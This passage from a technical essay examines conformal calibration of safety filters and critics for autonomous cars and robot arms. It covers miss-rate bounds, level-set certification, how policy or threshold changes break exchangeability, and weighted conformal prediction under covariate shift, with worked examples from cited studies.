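This is a share of all manoeuvres, so it has the same weakness as a limit on crashes per proposal: when danger is rare, the bound could fail in every unsafe case and still meet its target. That isn't far-fetched, since a critic may have seen few dangerous situations in training and be least accurate there. (The argument also takes "unsafe" to mean that the backup policy couldn't have kept the car clear, since the calibration runs measured the backup's margin.)

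### Calibrating on unsafe cases only

Limiting the miss rate means calibrating on unsafe cases alone. For a probability critic, where high scores mean danger, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* sorts the critic's scores for $n$ held-out unsafe actions and sets the threshold $\tau$ at the $k$-th smallest, with $k=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$. The filter passes an action only if it scores below $\tau$. A new unsafe action's score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the action gets through with probability at most $\alpha$. The rule still needs at least $1/\alpha-1$ held-out cases, but now they must all be unsafe.

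Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed a version of this rule for systems that warn a driver or operator. Their system predicts how a situation will unfold and computes a safety score from the prediction, such as the distance to the nearest car. A situation is unsafe if its true score would fall below a limit without a warning. The method ranks a new situation's predicted score among those of $M$ known unsafe situations, breaking ties at random. It issues a warning unless the new score is safer than nearly all of them, meaning its rank divided by $M+1$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$.

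Luo and colleagues prove that the miss rate is at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{1}{M+1}.$$

If the new situation is unsafe, its rank is uniform on $1,\dots,M+1$. A miss requires a rank above $(1-\varepsilon)(M+1)$, and at most $\varepsilon(M+1)+1$ ranks qualify. To reach a target $\varepsilon^*$, the developer therefore sets $\varepsilon=\varepsilon^*-1/(M+1)$. In practice, about one and a half times the minimum number of cases was reportedly enough, or roughly 30 unsafe cases for a 5% target.

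The experiments used recorded drives from two public data sets, nuScenes (952 scenes from Boston and Singapore) and Lyft (about 16,000 scenes), and an off-the-shelf model to predict where other road users would go. Moments from the same scene are correlated, so each scene contributed one sampled trajectory. Each calibration set contained only about 50 to 70 unsafe cases. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the bound and within one or two percentage points of the target. On nuScenes, fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning.

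Miss rates varied considerably around their averages, although Luo and colleagues describe the variance between splits as very low. For Lyft at a 6% target, the variance was 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. This is unsurprising, because with 50 unsafe cases the Beta distribution alone would give a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. But a developer with one such calibration set shouldn't assume that the true miss rate is close to 6%.

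A developer can ask for high confidence in the miss rate of a threshold set from a single calibration set. Luo and colleagues argue that this takes a number of unsafe cases proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ for their method. By their formula, a 5% limit with 90% confidence needs at least 461 unsafe cases. I think this exaggerates the difference. If the threshold is the most safe-looking score among $M$ unsafe cases, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ is $(1-\varepsilon)^M$, which drops below 10% at 45 cases. That is a little over twice their method's minimum of 19, although a threshold that catches every unsafe calibration case will also cause more false alarms.

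Another advantage of calibrating on unsafe cases is that the guarantee still holds when the share of unsafe situations changes, as long as the new unsafe situations resemble those used for calibration. Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples from the nuScenes calibration data, so that unsafe ones were over-represented, and saw little change in performance.

The guarantee applies to each moment of a new drive separately, even though those moments are correlated, because any single moment can be exchangeable with calibration cases from other drives. Misses may still cluster, with several in the same drive or across many cars at once. Luo and colleagues suggest that this clustering matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet.

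### Shifting the level set

Engineers who use reachability critics often want a map of safe starting states. The critic proposes one: every state with a positive value. Some of those states will be unsafe because the critic is wrong, so the engineer raises the cut-off from zero to some $\delta$ and keeps only the states with $\hat V(x)>\delta$. Lin and Bansal developed a conformal method for choosing $\delta$ in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023). Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, state the guarantee as follows. With confidence at least $1-\beta$,

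$$\mathbb{P}\big(x\text{ is unsafe}\ \big|\ \hat V(x)>\delta\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

This limits the fraction of states accepted by the filter that are unsafe. As in *Learn then Test*, the guarantee holds for the specific threshold the engineer selects, unless the calibration sample is unrepresentative, which has probability $\beta$.

To check a candidate $\delta$, the engineer samples $N$ states above it, simulates the backup policy from each, and counts the failures. If there are $m$, the standard binomial condition for accepting $\delta$ is

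$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $m$ or fewer failures if the true unsafe share were exactly $\varepsilon$. This sum is the same kind of binomial tail as in the Beta distribution above. With no failures among 1,000 states, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of states are unsafe. With five failures, the limit is about 1.05%.

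*A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition for controllers that balance safety against performance. The search starts with a strict cut-off and loosens it until the condition fails. However, the printed sum stops at $m-1$ when $m$ samples fail. With no failures, the sum would be empty, and the theorem would certify any $\varepsilon$, however small, from a single sample. Extending the sum to $m$ avoids this.

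A simulator can easily generate enough samples for high confidence. Feng and colleagues use $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$, which requires about 36,800 simulated states if none of them fails. With $\beta=0.05$, the requirement would be about 3,000.

In a test of this result on a simulated racing car, the learned controller alone crashed in all 30 runs, after 36 metres on average. With a filter based on the critic, the car had no collisions in 30 runs of 25 seconds and averaged 187 metres when it started from states inside the certified set. The filter blended the controller's action with a safer one instead of switching to a backup.

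Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, measured the drawbacks of the shift. Their filter had to keep three simulated cars from colliding while changing the proposed steering as little as possible. They ran the learned safe policy from 3 million starting states and compared each predicted margin with the smallest margin that followed. They then tested the original and shifted critics at three filter settings, from cautious to aggressive.

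| Filter setting | Wrongly called safe, original | Wrongly called safe, shifted | Wrongly called unsafe, original | Wrongly called unsafe, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Medium | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 12.0% |
| Aggressive | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |

The percentages are shares of all test runs. At the aggressive setting, removing errors that affected 2.2% of runs meant rejecting 16% that would have been fine. (In these papers a "false positive" is a state wrongly called safe, while for Luo and colleagues it is an unnecessary warning.) On physical robots, filters using this kind of critic still averaged 0.2 to 1.8 collisions per minute, compared with 7.4 for the unfiltered controller. With the filters on, more than half of the collisions happened outside the region where the critic was trained.

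The level-set guarantee also depends on how the engineer samples states. Feng and colleagues sample uniformly from the state space to measure the certified set, but a car doesn't visit states uniformly. If the unsafe states in the certified set lie along its edge, and the task policy often drives close to that edge, the car will meet unsafe states more often than the guarantee implies.

### The same 5% under three guarantees

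The methods bound different probabilities, so the same percentage can mean very different numbers of crashes. Suppose the filter checks 10,000 proposals. With a careful task policy, 200 of them are unsafe and the filter passes 9,000. With a bold one, 3,000 are unsafe and it passes 6,000. The last two columns show how many unsafe actions each guarantee would allow at a 5% level.

| Calibration method | Event limited to 5% | Careful policy | Bold policy |
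|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases only | Passed, given that the action is unsafe | 10 | 150 |
| Overestimation score | Both passed and unsafe | 500 | 500 |
| Shifted level set | Unsafe, given that the filter passes it | 450 | 300 |

The last two limits guarantee nothing for the careful policy, because they exceed its total of 200 unsafe proposals. A developer can fix this by choosing a smaller percentage. At the 0.1% that Feng and colleagues use, the level-set limit would be 9 unsafe actions for the careful policy and 6 for the bold one. The overestimation limit would be 10 for both.

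When danger is rare, calibrating on unsafe cases gives the most useful limit at a given percentage, but unsafe cases are also hard to collect. If 2% of proposals are unsafe, the developers need to record about 950 proposals to get 19 unsafe ones. Because the overestimation score uses every recorded case, safe or not, it is the easiest to calibrate but also the least informative when danger is rare.

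### What a poor critic costs

The rank argument holds even if the critic is inaccurate. If the critic gives many unsafe actions low scores, the calibration set includes those scores, and the threshold drops until the filter catches enough unsafe actions. Safe actions that score above this lower threshold become false alarms, so the number of false alarms depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe actions overlap.

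Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot gripper. They used a network that predicts whether a grasp will succeed and calibrated a warning for failures. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. Raising the target to 10% increased the miss rate to 10% and reduced false alarms to 4%. When they mixed random noise into the predictions, the miss rate stayed within its bound at every noise level, but false alarms increased.

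Finally, they replaced the predictions with random numbers. The miss rate still stayed within its limit, but the system gave false alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps. We should expect this, because if the score carries no information, a system that has to flag 95% of failures will also flag 95% of successes.

Too little data has a similar effect, even when the critic is good. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning rule uses only the ordering of scores and guarantees a miss rate of at most $\varepsilon$ from $T$ unsafe cases, its false-alarm rate is at least $1-(T+1)\varepsilon$. With nine unsafe cases and a 5% target, at least half the safe situations will trigger a warning.

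*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) compares two critics on a physical robot arm. The arm held an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and its task policy tried to pour. Before each movement, a world model (a network that predicts how the scene will change under planned actions) estimated the probability of a spill, and the arm stopped if the estimate reached the threshold. One critic's world model received only camera images, which don't show whether the bottle is full. The other's also received touch-sensor data from the gripper.

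The researchers let the arm spill rice 50 times. The camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one. The researchers then calibrated each filter to miss at most 12% of spills. With 50 cases, the threshold is the sixth-lowest predicted probability, because $\lfloor0.12\times51\rfloor=6$. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

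| Bottle | Result | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Spilled | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | Stopped needlessly | 82% | 40% |

Each percentage comes from 50 new trials. Both filters let seven full bottles spill, which is close to the 12% target given the small sample (95% interval: 6% to 27%). Calibration had made the two filters equally safe, but to reach that level of safety, the camera-only filter blocked pouring from most empty bottles. Because a trial ended as soon as the filter intervened, a single high estimate counted as a needless stop.

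Level-set methods certify less of the state space when the critic is poor. Feng and colleagues compared networks trained to satisfy the reachability equation, networks trained to copy solutions found by simulation, and networks trained to do both. The table shows how much of the state space they could certify with each type.

| System | Equation only | Simulated solutions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
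| Drone moving vertically | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Quadrotor | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Racing car | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |

For the vertical drone, the true safe set can be computed, and it covers 26.2% of the space. The combined method certified nearly all of that set. The network trained to copy simulated solutions had a mean squared error of 0.41, far lower than the 7.81 of the equation-only network, but neither network yielded any certified states. With a tolerance of 0.1%, even a fairly small number of unsafe states with high predicted values can push the cut-off above the values of all other states.

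A poor critic can also come with a poor backup policy, because developers usually train the two together. In a second task by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the backup policy was supposed to lift the pan before it overheated. The filter trained only on ordinary camera images tended to intervene early enough, but in 17 of 20 trials its backup policy left the pan where it was, which no change to the threshold would have fixed.

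## Why the guarantee fails when the policy or the threshold changes

A conformal threshold can compensate for a bad critic, but not for calibration data that no longer resemble the situations the car encounters. Deployment can break exchangeability in several ways, which call for different remedies.

### States from the same drive

A car that checks ten actions a second produces 600 states in a one-minute drive, so 19 such drives produce 11,400. The critic's errors on these states are not independent. If the critic misjudges an oncoming car at one moment, it will probably make a similar error a tenth of a second later. If the error stayed constant throughout each drive, the log would contain only 19 different errors. Coverage would then vary by about 6.5 percentage points from one calibration set to another, but a developer who counted every state would expect it to vary by only about 0.3.

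Tabbara and colleagues avoid this by using only one randomly chosen state from each simulated run, so their 10,000 calibration states required 10,000 runs.

### A new policy visits other states

Suppose the overtaking car makes two kinds of unsafe proposal. Some start too late, and the filter misses 2% of these. Others involve an unusually fast oncoming car, which the critic handles poorly, and the filter misses 20% of these. Under the policy that supplied the calibration data, five in six unsafe proposals were late starts, so the overall miss rate was 5%. After a software update, the car overtakes more aggressively, and half of its unsafe proposals involve fast oncoming traffic. The miss rate rises to 11%, although the critic, the threshold and the outcome of each type of manoeuvre have not changed.

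When a new policy changes how often each situation occurs, the result is covariate shift. Calibrating on unsafe cases alone protects against a change in how many proposals are unsafe, but not against a change in which kinds of unsafe proposal come up. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, by Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, shows how to reweight the old data if developers know how much more or less often each situation occurs under the new policy.

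### When the label depends on the policy

Reweighting works only if the same situation still leads to the same outcomes at the same rates. If the critic's label is whether the filtered car eventually crashes, changing the policy can break this condition. Suppose the car starts to pull out with 200 metres of clear road ahead. Under the old policy, it dropped back whenever the gap closed faster than expected, and 2% of these manoeuvres ended in a crash. Under the new policy, it presses on, and 8% end in one. The old calibration labels are then wrong for the new policy, and reweighting the situations won't correct them.

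Labelling each state by the margin that a fixed backup policy achieves from it avoids this concept shift, and Tabbara and colleagues do so. From each sampled state $s_t$, they run the learned backup policy until the car fails or reaches a time limit, and then compute the label backwards through the run:

$$V^*(s_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s_t)+\gamma\min\{\ell(s_t),\,V^*(s_{t+1})\}.$$

Because of the discount, these labels can be positive at states from which the backup later crashes, just as a reachability critic's values can. If a run reaches the time limit, the recursion starts from the critic's estimate of the last state, so any error in that estimate carries over into the label. The labels are also valid only for the current backup, so retraining it requires relabelling the calibration states.

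### What the log leaves out

A developer without a simulator has to work from records of the filtered car, and the filter's interventions change the outcomes in those records. In the earlier example of 1,000 manoeuvres, 100 scored above 0.2, and 90 of those ended in a crash when the filter was off. With the filter on and the threshold at 0.2, the car brakes in all 100 cases. Suppose the backup prevents all but five of the crashes. The log then shows only five crashes among the 100 high scores, so a developer who ignores the effect of the braking will conclude that the critic greatly exaggerates the danger. Recalibrating on this log would raise the threshold and bring back many of the crashes the filter had been preventing.

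Excluding the overridden cases avoids this mistake but leaves no data above 0.2. The other 900 cases are enough to test a stricter threshold, because the log records what followed every action that such a threshold would pass. They aren't enough to test a looser one, which would also pass some actions scored above 0.2.

If the label is instead the backup's margin, it is missing whenever the filter lets the task policy continue, because the backup never runs. Even after an intervention, the record is often incomplete, because the filter returns control to the task policy as soon as that policy's proposals look safe again. Developers who want these labels therefore need a simulator, or separate test runs in which the backup stays in control to the end.

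### The threshold changes its own data

Calibration changes how the car drives, because the threshold determines when the backup takes over. Tabbara and colleagues collected their calibration runs with a filter that intervened when the critic's value fell to zero. Calibration raised that threshold to $\hat q$, so the deployed filter handed control to the backup earlier. They acknowledge that this can break exchangeability. Repeating the calibration with the new threshold may not solve the problem, because it produces another threshold, which changes the data again.

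*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example where this loop makes the guarantee fail completely. Its method calibrates the error of a model of the system's motion rather than a critic's error, and its filter adjusts the control input instead of switching to a backup, but the circularity is the same.

The system's state is a single number $x$, which starts between 0 and 1, and the system is safe as long as $x\ge 0$. In the engineer's model, $x$ moves in the direction of the control input $u$, with $\dot x=u$. In the real system, $x$ moves in the opposite direction, with $\dot x=-(1+x)u$. The calibration policy always applies a small negative input, $u=-0.3$. In the model, this input lowers $x$ towards the unsafe region, but in the real system it raises $x$, so every calibration run is safe.

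In runs lasting 2 time units, the 90% quantile of the model's largest error is 1.34, which the filter uses as its allowance for model error. To stay safe with this allowance, the filter replaces the negative input with a positive one, which drives $x$ below zero in every run. The model's largest error is then at least 2.68 in every run, compared with at most 1.39 in the calibration runs, so coverage drops from 90% to zero.

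Recalibrating makes this system worse. With an allowance of $r$, the filter applies an input of $r$ when $x$ crosses zero, and the model's error there is $2r$. The next allowance is therefore at least 2.68 and the one after that at least 5.35, so the allowance always stays below the largest error.

A model with reversed controls is an extreme case, but it shows that a perfect safety record under the calibration policy does not guarantee safety once the threshold changes. A guarantee also requires a limit on how much the errors change with the policy. Methods that resolve the loop add an assumption of this kind.

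### When other road users react

The bolder car may also change how other people behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) had earlier described a similar loop between a car and a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path, uses past prediction errors to set a safety radius around it, and stays outside that radius. If the car accelerates, the pedestrian may decide not to cross, so data from slow cars aren't exchangeable with data from faster ones.

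In their simulation, the pedestrian walks at a speed of 0.5 and also moves away from the car, faster when the car is closer. Their formula gives an extra speed of 0.1 when the car is three units away and 0.5 when it is one unit away. The predictor does not account for this reaction. A smaller safety radius lets the car pass closer, so the pedestrian moves aside more and the prediction errors grow. The smaller radius may then no longer be valid.

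Labelling by backup rollouts gives partial protection here, because a pedestrian should respond to the backup's braking in the same way whichever task policy brought the car to a given state. This no longer holds if people learn over several months that the new cars always yield, and start stepping out in front of them.

Some methods assume that reactions are negligible. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) assumes that the robot's actions don't change how the other agents move. As a rough check, the paper groups simulated runs by how close the agents came to one another and compares the prediction errors. The errors had almost the same distribution in the three groups with the closest approaches. The distribution differed somewhat in the group where agents stayed at least 3.5 metres apart, which contained fewer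 runs.

This check is indirect because it doesn't compare the other agents' behaviour under different robot policies. A better sign is that the intervals contained the agents' true positions 99% of the time when the filter was running, matching the target. With four other agents, the filter also reduced collisions from 49 to 10. But the 99% is an average over all predictions, so coverage could be worse in the few close encounters that matter most.

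The environment can also change for reasons unrelated to the car. An icy road causes concept shift whichever label the developers chose, and more calibration data from dry roads won't help.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage under any kind of shift. The bound uses the *total variation distance* $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

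Let $S$ be the sequence of $n$ calibration scores followed by the new score, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the same sequence after the new score and the $i$-th calibration score swap places. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

$$\mathbb{P}(S_{n+1}\le\hat q)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(S,S^{(i)}\big).$$

If the scores are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so every term in the sum is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If they are independent, each term is at most twice the distance between the distribution of the $i$-th score and that of the new score.

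For example, suppose the developers of the overtaking car have a large calibration set, and 90% coverage requires a correction of 2.5 metres. They then update the task policy, and the critic's errors change as follows.

| Critic's overestimate of the margin | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| Up to 1 m | 30% | 28% |
| 1 to 2.5 m | 15% | 19% |
| More than 2.5 m | 10% | 18% |

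If the errors have the same distribution within each band under both policies, the total variation distance is the sum of the increases, $0.04+0.08=0.12$. The bound doubles this distance, allowing a loss of 24 points, so it guarantees only 66% coverage. The actual coverage is 82%. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) writes the coverage gap as the difference between the two cumulative distributions at the threshold, which here is 8 points.

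A simpler bound applies when all the calibration scores come from the same distribution. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the coverage gap then can't exceed the total variation distance itself, which guarantees 78% coverage in the example. The bound from Barber and colleagues is more useful for a log that mixes several versions of the policy, because it averages over the calibration cases. If half of those cases came from the new policy and half from the old one, it would also guarantee 78%.

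Both bounds become useless when the shift is large. For a target of 90%, the simpler bound guarantees nothing once the distance reaches 0.9, and the bound with the factor of two guarantees nothing once it reaches 0.45. In the example with reversed controls, the old and new errors don't overlap, so the distance is 1.

Even a small shift is a problem if failures are supposed to be rare. If the developers had calibrated for 99% coverage instead, the simpler bound would allow the error rate to rise from 1% to 13% at a distance of 0.12, and to double at a distance of only 0.01.

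The distance is also hard to measure. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating it impractical without access to the densities of the two distributions. Developers could estimate it roughly from labelled runs of the new policy, as in the table, but with enough of those runs they could recalibrate instead. Knowing the distance also wouldn't show them whether the filter has become less safe or just more cautious, because, as Barber and colleagues note, a shift can raise coverage as well as lower it.

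Barber and colleagues also stress that a bound based on the distance between scores can be much tighter than one based on the distance between states. If the new policy always drives faster than the old one did, the distance between the two distributions of states is 1, but the critic's errors may hardly have changed.

### Five critics on a simulated highway

Tabbara and colleagues tested calibrated filters on a manoeuvre much like the running example. A simulated car has to overtake a slower vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction. The ten-dimensional state consists of the position and speed of all three vehicles and the heading of the controlled car. The filter controls acceleration and turning. The hand-written task policy keeps the car near the middle of the road at a steady speed and ignores the other vehicles. A run counts as a violation if the car hits another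 vehicle or leaves the road, and as a success if it passes both vehicles and reaches the end of the highway within 200 steps.

The researchers trained five reachability critics, each with its own backup policy. Only the random numbers that initialized the networks differed between training runs. They calibrated each critic with 10,000 states and tested each filter in 50 runs. The table gives the results for $\alpha=0.06$, in order of the correction $\hat q$. The 95% intervals are exact binomial intervals calculated from the 50 test runs.

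| Filter | Correction $\hat q$ | Violations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% | 0–11% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% | 0–14% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% | 1–17% |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% | 2–19% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% | 12–36% |
| No filter | – | 46% | 32–61% |

Every filter did better than the task policy alone, but the larger a critic's correction, the more violations it had. If the corrections were unrelated to safety, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120. A larger correction is supposed to compensate for larger errors, and it did in the rice-pouring experiment, where the good and bad critics let the same number of bottles spill. One possible reason for the difference is that those trials ended at the first intervention, so stopping early couldn't take the robot arm into unfamiliar situations. On the highway, the car has to keep driving after the backup takes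 over.

The study is a fairly clean test of how a new threshold affects the data. The other vehicles keep their lanes and speeds instead of reacting, the labels come from rollouts of a fixed backup, and each run contributes only one state. An unlucky calibration sample is also an unlikely explanation, since coverage should vary by only about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 independent cases.

However, a violation rate of 22% doesn't prove that the 94% coverage guarantee failed. That guarantee applies to the critic's error at a single moment, but a run can last 200 steps. Tabbara and colleagues report how often the car crashed or left the road, but not how often the error bound held while the filter was running.

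They also tested other values of $\alpha$. They expected a smaller $\alpha$ to reduce violations because it gives a larger correction and earlier interventions, but the violation rate didn't fall consistently. They suggest the small number of test runs and distribution shift as explanations.

The small sample could easily account for an uneven trend. If a stricter setting cut the true violation rate from 8% to 4%, the stricter filter would still look no safer in about 27% of comparisons with 50 runs at each setting. Detecting that improvement with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 550 runs per setting.

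Fifty runs are enough to show that the critics aren't all equally good. If they were, differences as large as those in the table would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Nearly all of this evidence comes from critic 2, though. The other four have violation rates of 2% to 8%, which are consistent with a single underlying rate.

During training, the backup took over only when the task policy was about to enter a state the critic classified as unsafe. With a stricter threshold, it takes over earlier, in states where it had little practice and might behave unpredictably. Tabbara and colleagues think this shift affected all five filters, and critic 2 the most, because its large correction activated the backup too often.

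This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The correction measures how far the critic overestimates what its own backup can achieve, so a poor backup could cause both the large correction and the violations. Critic 2 was the exception across the tested values of $\alpha$, which suggests a general weakness. Its correction of 2.37 was also fairly modest. The study multiplies distances by 10 to get the margin, so this corresponds to 0.24 units of extra clearance on a road 2 units wide. Running all five filters with the same threshold would help separate the two explanations, as would testing each backup from the states where its filter now intervenes.

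Tabbara and colleagues also combined the five critics into one filter, which intervenes only when all of them, after correction, rate the proposed action as unsafe. It then follows the backup whose critic gives the highest corrected value. Violations were 4% when the filter could switch backups at every step and 6% when it kept the same one throughout an intervention. The combined filter did about as well as the better critics, even though it included critic 2.

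Calibrating five critics separately to 94% coverage doesn't guarantee 94% coverage for the filter that combines them. Each critic's corrected value can be too high up to 6% of the time, and the filter uses the highest of the five, so the separate guarantees only ensure that the filter is wrong at most 30% of the time. Tabbara and colleagues therefore finalize the filter they would deploy, then certify it on new runs.

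## Reweighting old data to match the new policy

New test runs are expensive, but the developers of the overtaking car may already have a large log from the old policy. Weighted conformal prediction reuses that log. It weights each logged case by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, then computes the threshold from the weighted scores.

### Where the weights come from

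Let $X_i$ be the situation in calibration case $i$ (a state, or a state with a proposed action) and $Y_i$ its outcome. Situations have density $p(x)$ under the old policy and $\tilde p(x)$ under the new one, with likelihood ratio $w(x)=\tilde p(x)/p(x)$. Outcomes in a given situation have the same distribution under both policies, so this is covariate shift.

Ordinary split conformal prediction works because the new score is equally likely to have any rank. To see what replaces this, suppose someone shuffles the new case in with the $n$ calibration cases, so that we know all $n+1$ cases but not which one is new. If case $i$ is the new one, the joint density is

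$$\tilde p(x_i)\,p(y_i\mid x_i)\prod_{j\neq i}p(x_j)\,p(y_j\mid x_j)\;=\;w(x_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n+1}p(x_j)\,p(y_j\mid x_j).$$

The product on the right is the same whichever case is new, so it cancels. Case $i$ is therefore the new one with probability $w(x_i)/\sum_j w(x_j)$. Without a shift, every weight is 1 and the probability is $1/(n+1)$, as before.

The new score therefore falls at or below the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the weighted scores with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Since the filter doesn't know the new score when it has to act, Tibshirani and colleagues put that score's share of the weight at infinity, which can only raise the quantile. For a new situation $x$, the threshold is the smallest $\hat q(x)$ for which

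$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i\le \hat q(x)} w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j)+w(x)}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

or infinity if no calibration score is large enough. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant changes nothing, so developers only need the ratio up to a constant.

The general condition behind this proof is *weighted exchangeability*. It requires the joint density to factor as $\prod_i w_i(z_i)\cdot g(z_1,\dots,z_{n+1})$, where $g$ doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Covariate shift is the special case in which $w_i=1$ for every calibration case. Independent cases from several old policies also satisfy this condition, although their weights don't simplify as much.

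### A threshold that can be infinite

Suppose the developers have nine scores, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 metres, and want 80% coverage. The unweighted threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.8. Suppose also that the two largest scores come from situations the new policy reaches three times as often as the old one did. Those two scores each have weight 3, and the other seven each have weight 1. The table shows the share of the total weight at or below each score, for a new situation with weight 1 and for one with weight 4.

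| Score | Weight | Cumulative share, new weight 1 | Cumulative share, new weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 1 each | 50% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 71% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 93% | 76% |
| Infinity | 1 or 4 | 100% | 100% |

With a new weight of 1, the cumulative share passes 80% at a score of 0.9, so the threshold is 0.9. With a new weight of 4, all nine scores together reach only 76%, so the threshold is infinite and the filter intervenes whatever margin the critic predicts.

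In general, the threshold is finite only if

$$w(x)\ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i),$$

which here means a new weight of at most 3.25. When all the weights are equal, this becomes the familiar minimum of $1/\alpha-1$ calibration cases.

An infinite threshold is reasonable when developers have too few comparable cases for a situation, but it gives control to a backup policy that may have little experience there. It also covers every outcome, which raises average coverage and can hide weak coverage elsewhere. If half of the situations had infinite thresholds, a filter with 90% coverage overall could have only 80% in the other half.

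### Effective sample size

Weighting makes a calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

The nine scores above have an effective sample size of $13^2/25\approx 6.8$. For the bolder car described earlier, the share of unsafe proposals with fast oncoming traffic rose from a sixth to a half, so those proposals have weight 3, while late starts have weight 0.6. A log of 120 unsafe proposals, 20 with fast traffic and 100 late starts, therefore has an effective sample size of about 67.

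Tibshirani and colleagues tested the approximation on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They fitted a model to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and created a known covariate shift by resampling the test cases. With a coverage target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered an average of 90.2% of outcomes without the shift but only 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

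Coverage now varied more across the 5,000 random splits of the data. When the researchers ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data with only $\hat n$ calibration cases, coverage varied by almost exactly the same amount, so the smaller effective sample size accounted for the extra variation.

Developers can't tell from effective sample size alone whether a particular threshold will be finite, since that also depends on the new situation's weight. Weighting also removes the general upper limit on coverage that holds without weights. One heavily weighted case can push the threshold far beyond what the target requires, causing more false alarms in a safety filter.

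### States the old policy never reached

Weights can correct for situations that were rare under the old policy, but not for situations that never occurred. If the old car never pulled out with less than 100 metres of clear road, its log contains no information about how the critic performs at shorter distances. For those situations, the likelihood ratio and the correct threshold are both infinite.

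This lack of overlap is common in safety filtering. For example, developers can't reweight a filtered car's log to estimate how a looser threshold would perform. Policies that always choose the same action in a given state cause a similar problem. If two such policies steer even slightly differently, neither ever takes the other's action, and the ratio of their action probabilities is either zero or infinite. Developers can keep some overlap by adding randomness to the old policy's actions, but on a public road that means deliberately taking some actions that rank lower under the policy.

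A critic that scores states by how well a fixed backup performs from them is easier to handle, because two policies can reach the same states through different actions. But developers then need to know how often each policy visits each state, which they usually have to estimate.

### When the weights are estimates

One way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell old situations from new ones. If it gives situation $x$ a probability $\hat c(x)$ of being new, then $\hat c(x)/(1-\hat c(x))$ is proportional to the estimated likelihood ratio. This requires only a record of the situations that arise under the new policy, not their outcomes. On the wing-noise data, two types of classifier both gave average coverage of 91.0%, but one, a random forest, sometimes produced much longer intervals.

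The random forest sometimes gave a case a probability of 1 of being new, which implied an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This is a sensible numerical fix for their data but could be dangerous in a filter. The limit caps the weight at 99. With 1,000 old cases of average weight 1, the threshold for 90% coverage is finite for any new weight up to 111. A car in a state the old policy never reached would therefore get a finite threshold based entirely on other kinds of states.

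Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, bound the effect of errors in the weights, extending a result by Lei and Candès. If $\hat w$ is the estimated weight and both sets of weights average 1 over the old data, coverage is at least

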